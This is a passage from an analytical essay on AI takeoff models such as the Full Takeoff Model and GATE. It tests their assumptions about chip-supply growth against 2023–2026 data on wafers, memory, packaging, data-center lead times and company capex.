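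Memory falls in between. Micron, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, although higher prices may account for some of the increase. New American export controls also gave American designers a one-time increase in supply by redirecting memory from Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before the controls cut off most of that trade.

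### What GATE would have charged

GATE has no fixed ceiling on hardware growth, so fast growth cannot directly contradict it. Its cost formula predicts how much buyers would have paid for that growth.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so deliveries were at least twice the opening stock. With GATE's default settings, deliveries on that scale would make the average chip cost 39 times its list price and the last one 125 times. If deliveries are instead measured against the stock as it grows during the year, the average chip would still cost about 12 times its list price.

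Buyers paid a far smaller multiple than this. The average price in 2025 was $14,000 per H100-equivalent. If that had included a multiple of 39, the same computing power would have cost about $360 in a market without any hurry. With the multiple of 12, it would have cost about $1,200. Both prices are less than a third of what the four designers spent on components that year, which was $52 billion, or around $3,800 per H100-equivalent.

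These figures give only a rough sense of how large the markup for speed could have been. Buyers paid a little under four times what the components cost, and the difference covers chip design, assembly and the profit Nvidia would earn in a calm market, as well as any scarcity premium. The $3,800 component cost includes component makers' own scarcity profits, so the true premium might be somewhat higher. In Epoch AI's range, the lowest average multiple is 4.3, from a timescale of one year and an exponent of 3. Only settings near those values come close to the observed prices, and only if everything above the component cost counts as a cost of hurrying.

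Component costs also moved in the opposite direction from what GATE implies. From 2024 to 2025, designers' spending on components grew 2.4-fold while new installed compute grew 2.7-fold, so components became cheaper per operation during one of the industry's fastest expansions.

GATE's cost curve might fit a later period, once chipmakers have no more production lines to switch over, but the model applies it from the first year.

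### Where buyers are waiting

The bottlenecks have moved toward inputs that take longer to expand. Packaging was the first bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, and the shortage eased as new lines opened during 2025. Memory became the tightest constraint that year. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to be a more serious problem over the next few years. This is roughly the order one would expect if lead times mattered, since the quickest shortage to fix eased first and the slowest is only now starting to limit production.

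Large customers have also reportedly offered to finance new production lines and lithography machines for SK Hynix, the biggest memory supplier. In GATE, such a buyer would pay more and get the chips the same year, while in the Full Takeoff Model the buyer could do nothing to get more. Paying for a supplier's machines makes sense only if spending now adds capacity later.

Rising memory costs are weaker evidence than they seem, because each chip also carries more memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* finds that memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than double the H200's 141, so the share would have risen even at constant prices.

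Data centers are late too. Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were slow to deliver capacity it had arranged, according to Fitzgerald. That is only 3% of its budget, and it is unclear from this explanation whether chips, buildings or electricity caused the delay. Meta's plans show the wait more clearly. It has committed to pay a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, where its leases begin in 2029 and 2028, respectively.

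Buyers' commitments to future spending are the clearest evidence of lead times in company accounts. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. The total equals more than five years of capex at its 2026 rate. It includes energy and covers many years, so it does not measure the hardware now on order. But a company that could get chips within a year of ordering them would have little reason to sign contracts on that scale.

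Power limits are harder to judge from these years. The 2.6-fold growth of installed compute contradicts the 15% annual growth that Stanford's course page derives from energy. According to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. Data centers used a small share of electricity when the boom began, so they could take power that others might have used, as AI chip designers did with wafers. Queues for new grid connections could still slow the next round of sites, even if they did not slow these.

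### The slowdown that Epoch AI forecast

Epoch AI forecast that a trillion-dollar stock of compute would arrive in 2035 instead of 2030, starting from OpenAI's growth of 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI has since sped up, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that its compute spending is growing about 3-fold a year and Anthropic's about 4-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If OpenAI's stock grew as fast as its spending now does, it would go from $15 billion in mid-2025 to a trillion dollars in spring 2029, sooner than on the trend that Epoch AI thought was too fast.

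Growth in AI compute did slow worldwide, but mostly before Epoch AI made the forecast. Quarterly additions grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some data suggest a further slowdown since then, but Epoch AI finds that it is not statistically significant and may be a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July. Growth in installed compute also slowed, from 3-fold in 2025 to 2.6-fold in the latest year. That drop is small, and some slowing would be expected anyway as the stock gets larger.

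The forecast clearly missed in its first year, but that does not settle the question of lead times. Anthropic's spending only recently reached about $40 billion a year. In Epoch AI's table, a company needs upgraded fabs at that level of spending, and new fabs, which take four to five years, at around $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been growing by taking a larger share of the chip supply.

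The forecast's weakest assumption has been that investors would wait for revenue before paying for each step. Alphabet's commitments are hard to reconcile with that, and all four companies plan to spend more next year.

A shortage of cash may still lead to the caution that Epoch AI expected. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left over after capex, was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that cash capex at the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow that quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plans. But companies that spend more than they earn have to borrow, and lenders may want to see revenue first.

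The Full Takeoff Model limits finance with a cap of 10% of world output. The four companies' capex is 0.66% of world output, so it could grow 15-fold before reaching the cap. Their cash flow is a much closer limit, and neither the Full Takeoff Model nor GATE includes it.

### A larger jump

AI chip production grew very quickly from 2023 to 2026, while the industries that supply it grew modestly. This shows that a ceiling of 25% a year is too low when AI uses only a few percent of the world's advanced wafers. But the growth in this period cannot be used to predict how fast supply would grow if demand jumped again from today's level, because much of the slack that made the first jump possible has gone.

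If AI companies had wanted ten times as many chips as they got in 2025, they would have needed 120% of the world's advanced wafer supply instead of 12%, leaving none for phones or laptops. Chips with 1.4 times the performance would have reduced this to about 86%. Less packaging and memory could have been diverted from other uses, because the four designers already took more than 90% of both in 2025, so nearly all of the increase would have needed new production lines.

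The jumps in takeoff models can be larger than that. GATE puts optimal AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 60 times the four companies' capex that year. Even a tenth of that spending would quickly use up the wafers that AI companies could still take from other buyers. After that, growth would depend on fabs that chipmakers had started years earlier, and a 25% ceiling that was far too strict in 2023 could be too generous.

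## How much the choice of limit changes a model's results

Most takeoffs in the FTM are shorter than the time needed to build a new leading-edge fab. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) reports a median takeoff length of 2.9 years from 10,000 simulations. Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, one takeoff in ten lasts 0.8 years or less. Epoch AI estimates that a major fab upgrade takes two years and a new leading-edge fab takes four to five.

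| Percentile | Takeoff length, main simulations (years) | With lower training requirements | Davidson's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

The main simulations assume that training a fully capable system would most likely take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. The second set lowers that to about 10^31. Interpolation between the percentiles puts roughly two thirds of the main takeoffs, and more than four fifths of those in the second set, at four and a half years or less. A fab begun at the start of one of these takeoffs would open after the takeoff had ended.

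The last column gives Davidson's own judgment, which adjusts for things the model leaves out. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, because AI abilities might jump suddenly, and lengthens takeoffs in general by about 30%. The two changes nearly cancel at the median. The 30% covers delays in putting AI to work in AI research, moving workers to new tasks and gathering training data, but not building fabs. Even if it did, it would allow only about ten months for all of these delays in a takeoff of median length.

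Construction can start before takeoff does, because investors begin ordering faster at wake-up. On the model's website, the *Monte Carlo analysis* page puts the median wake-up in mid-2036 and the median date for automating 20% of tasks about 1.7 years later. With that head start, a fab upgrade ordered at wake-up would open about four months into the takeoff. A new fab that took four and a half years would open 2.8 years in, just before the median takeoff ends. But the 1.7-year gap between medians is probably longer than the head start in a typical run, since the median dates for 20% and full automation are five years apart even though the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. If so, new fabs would open even later in the takeoff.

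### Why spending growth ranks low

Davidson also tested each parameter separately, moving it from its cautious to its aggressive value while the others stayed fixed. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he lists the seven that matter most for takeoff length, in order:

1. the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the effective-compute gap, meaning how many times more effective compute that takes than training AI that can do 20% of them
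3. how much research effort goes to waste when many people work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how far the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run

The growth of spending on chips is not on the list because it supplies only a small part of the growth in effective compute. Davidson's best guess for the effective-compute gap is a factor of 10,000. In a simplified version without AI automation, developers cover a factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips. The remaining factor of 1,000 has to come from spending, better chips and better software, which together grow at about 92% a year, continuously compounded, with spending supplying 22 of the 92 percentage points. At the combined rate, that takes 7.5 years, which he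 rounds to eight.

| Growth of spending on chips | Years to cover the factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 8.6 |
| 22% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 6.3 |

Across the range that Davidson found plausible, from 10% to 40%, the result changes by a little over two years. Shrinking the gap to a factor of 100 instead cuts the total to two or three years, because using a larger share of existing chips then covers half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

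AI automation shortens all of these times, and it speeds up research before it speeds up chip production. In a version of the model without bottlenecks, the *Takeoff speeds report* finds that AI contributes more than human investment to software and hardware research once it performs about 25% of cognitive tasks. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%. In the best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts 5 years with this feedback from AI automation and 14 years without it.

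I would not lean on the ranking too hard, though, and neither would its makers.

 

Epoch AI describes the analysis as superficial. The analysis varies a growth rate but never adds a delay, so it can't be used to measure the effect of a lead time. It also changes one parameter at a time, although the effect of spending growth depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Growth of 40% produces 2.4 times the annual chip output of 10% growth over 2.9 years, and more than 40 times as much over 12.5 years. The 10,000 simulations don't isolate the effect of spending growth either, because Davidson made investment in chips, chip research and software research tend to grow fast or slowly together.

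### The last two years before full automation

The FTM's limit on hardware loosens most just before full automation. Davidson reports how fast three quantities double at various times before that point. The last column below adds the model's rule for chip spending, in which compute's share of output grows by 19% a year on top of growth in output.

| Years before full automation | Hardware per dollar doubles every | Software efficiency doubles every | World output doubles every | Implied yearly growth of chip spending |
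|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years | 1.25-fold |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years | 1.3-fold |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 1.6-fold |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 3.3-fold |

Each figure is a separate median, so a whole row may not match any single simulation. Davidson also thinks output grows too fast in the model, because the model has no delays in deploying AI.

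Chip spending stays within or close to the range he found believable until about two years before the end, then more than triples in a year. Sales of AI chips did triple in 2023, but chipmakers did so by taking wafers from other products, whereas the FTM's rule covers all compute. The fabs for a tripling would have to be under construction several years earlier, when output was doubling only about every eight years.

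Suppose this wait holds growth in chip production at 1.3-fold a year through the last two years before full automation. Annual production at full automation is then about a quarter of what the FTM allows. The compute stock differs by less because it includes older chips. If deliveries were half the stock two years before full automation, the FTM's stock is about 1.7 times too large with chips of constant quality, and about three times too large if chips improve as fast as in the table.

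That rate of improvement, a doubling every 0.3 years, is a tenfold gain in a year. If a new chip took 16 weeks to go from silicon to shipment, it would be only half as good as the latest design by the time a customer received it. Existing production lines would also have to make nearly all of the new designs, because nobody could build or refit a fab between one doubling and the next.

Davidson estimates from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 that each doubling of cumulative research yields roughly five doublings of hardware per dollar. Chipmakers kept opening new generations of fabs during that period, so the estimate includes gains from new fabs. He expects that researchers can still specialize chips for AI on existing manufacturing processes in the short run, but that longer-run progress needs new kinds of hardware. This makes a few fast doublings believable, but a long series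 of them much less so.

Even so, the error has a limited effect on the model's timing. Suppose a stock of 100 receives deliveries of 50 a year, with no increase in the number of chips delivered. If hardware per dollar improves tenfold over the year, the stock reaches about 296. If the better designs all arrive a year late, it reaches 150. Software efficiency meanwhile rises 32-fold, so effective compute grows about 95-fold in the first case and 48-fold in the second. At that pace, software progress makes up the twofold difference in about ten weeks. The actual delay would be longer, since a smaller stock also leaves less compute for research.

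### Which results depend on new plant

Of a model's results, the date of the first human-level system depends least on fab construction, because a developer can enlarge the training run with better software and a larger share of existing chips. The shortest takeoffs rely mostly on that larger share, so adding a construction lead time to the model would barely change them.

The number of AI copies is more sensitive to the choice of limit. The FTM calculates it by dividing the world's effective compute by the compute one copy needs for the most demanding task, so overestimating the world's compute threefold also overestimates the number of copies threefold. This error matters only if fully capable AI takes so little compute to train that copies are scarce when it arrives.

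Davidson guesses that unlimited human-level AI, with no additional buildings or machines, would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up hardware research about 100-fold. So beyond a certain point, more chips add little to output without more factories, power plants and other construction.

The FTM has no lead times for those either. In its median run, output is doubling every 0.7 years one year before full automation. In Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, energy production takes more than two years to double even after full automation. Output could grow for a while without more energy, but hardly at that pace.

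Lead times would therefore strengthen the FTM's result that a slow takeoff is likely. *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a 74% chance of a slow takeoff, in which world output completes a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling begins. Slower construction would raise that chance by delaying the one-year doubling.

In *GATE*, the choice of limit mainly affects the first years. The model's adjustment costs depend on two parameters that nobody has measured. If the planner spends $11 trillion on hardware in the first year, starting from the default stock, the loosest settings in Epoch AI's range multiply the stock by about 15 and the tightest by 2.3, a sixfold difference in compute.

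When Potlogea and Ho switched on the two settings that discourage investment and a third that stops workers from moving to new tasks, growth was still explosive around the point of full automation. These settings add friction on the demand side but don't delay factory construction, so the test doesn't show how lead times would affect growth.

### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

The best argument that hardware limits hardly matter is that AI could improve its own software without new chips. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. If that more than doubles software efficiency, the same chips can now run more than 2,000 researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but more than twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes less than a year. Each doubling is then faster than the one before.

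The loop accelerates only if each doubling of research brings more than one doubling of software efficiency. Davidson's data on image recognition suggest about 2.5 doublings. He halves that to 1.25 because researchers get much quicker feedback on image recognition than they would on something nobody has built yet. His simulations use values from 0.8 to 5. He puts the chance of a temporary runaway of this kind at about 65%.

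Davidson also estimates how long software efficiency would take to double for the first time once AI can do all the research. A doubling now takes human researchers about 40,000 person-years, and he assumes it will take 4 million by then. If the training run uses 10^32 operations, a tenth of the hardware used for it could run 100 million AI researchers. By these figures they would finish in about two weeks, though Davidson says about a month. A fab upgrade takes at least 24 times as long.

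This argument depends on how much compute the research uses. Software researchers test ideas by running experiments, so the FTM gives physical compute a fixed share of the work. Some ideas also need a training run lasting months. If experiments are the bottleneck, or if each doubling of research input yields less than one doubling of software efficiency, software can keep accelerating only while the compute stock does. Fab lead times would then slow software as well as hardware, and the FTM's optimistic assumptions about chip production would shorten its takeoffs considerably.

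### If the date is 2027

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update puts full automation of AI research in 2027. In the FTM, only the earliest tenth of runs reach that point before mid-2029. Most runs that early have low training requirements, which also shorten takeoff.

No fab or upgrade ordered after the forecast came out would be ready in time for a takeoff in 2027. A fab upgrade begun in December 2026 would be finished around the end of 2028, and a new leading-edge fab in 2031. Chips made in 2027 come from upgrades that chipmakers ordered by 2025 and from new fabs they began building in 2022 or 2023, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI companies could still take wafers from other buyers within months, if there were enough packaging and memory.

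A growth ceiling adds little to a model of that scenario, because order books and the share of wafers going to AI give a more precise limit. If full automation comes in the early 2030s instead, the fabs that chipmakers start now will be open, and the number they start depends on the demand they expect.
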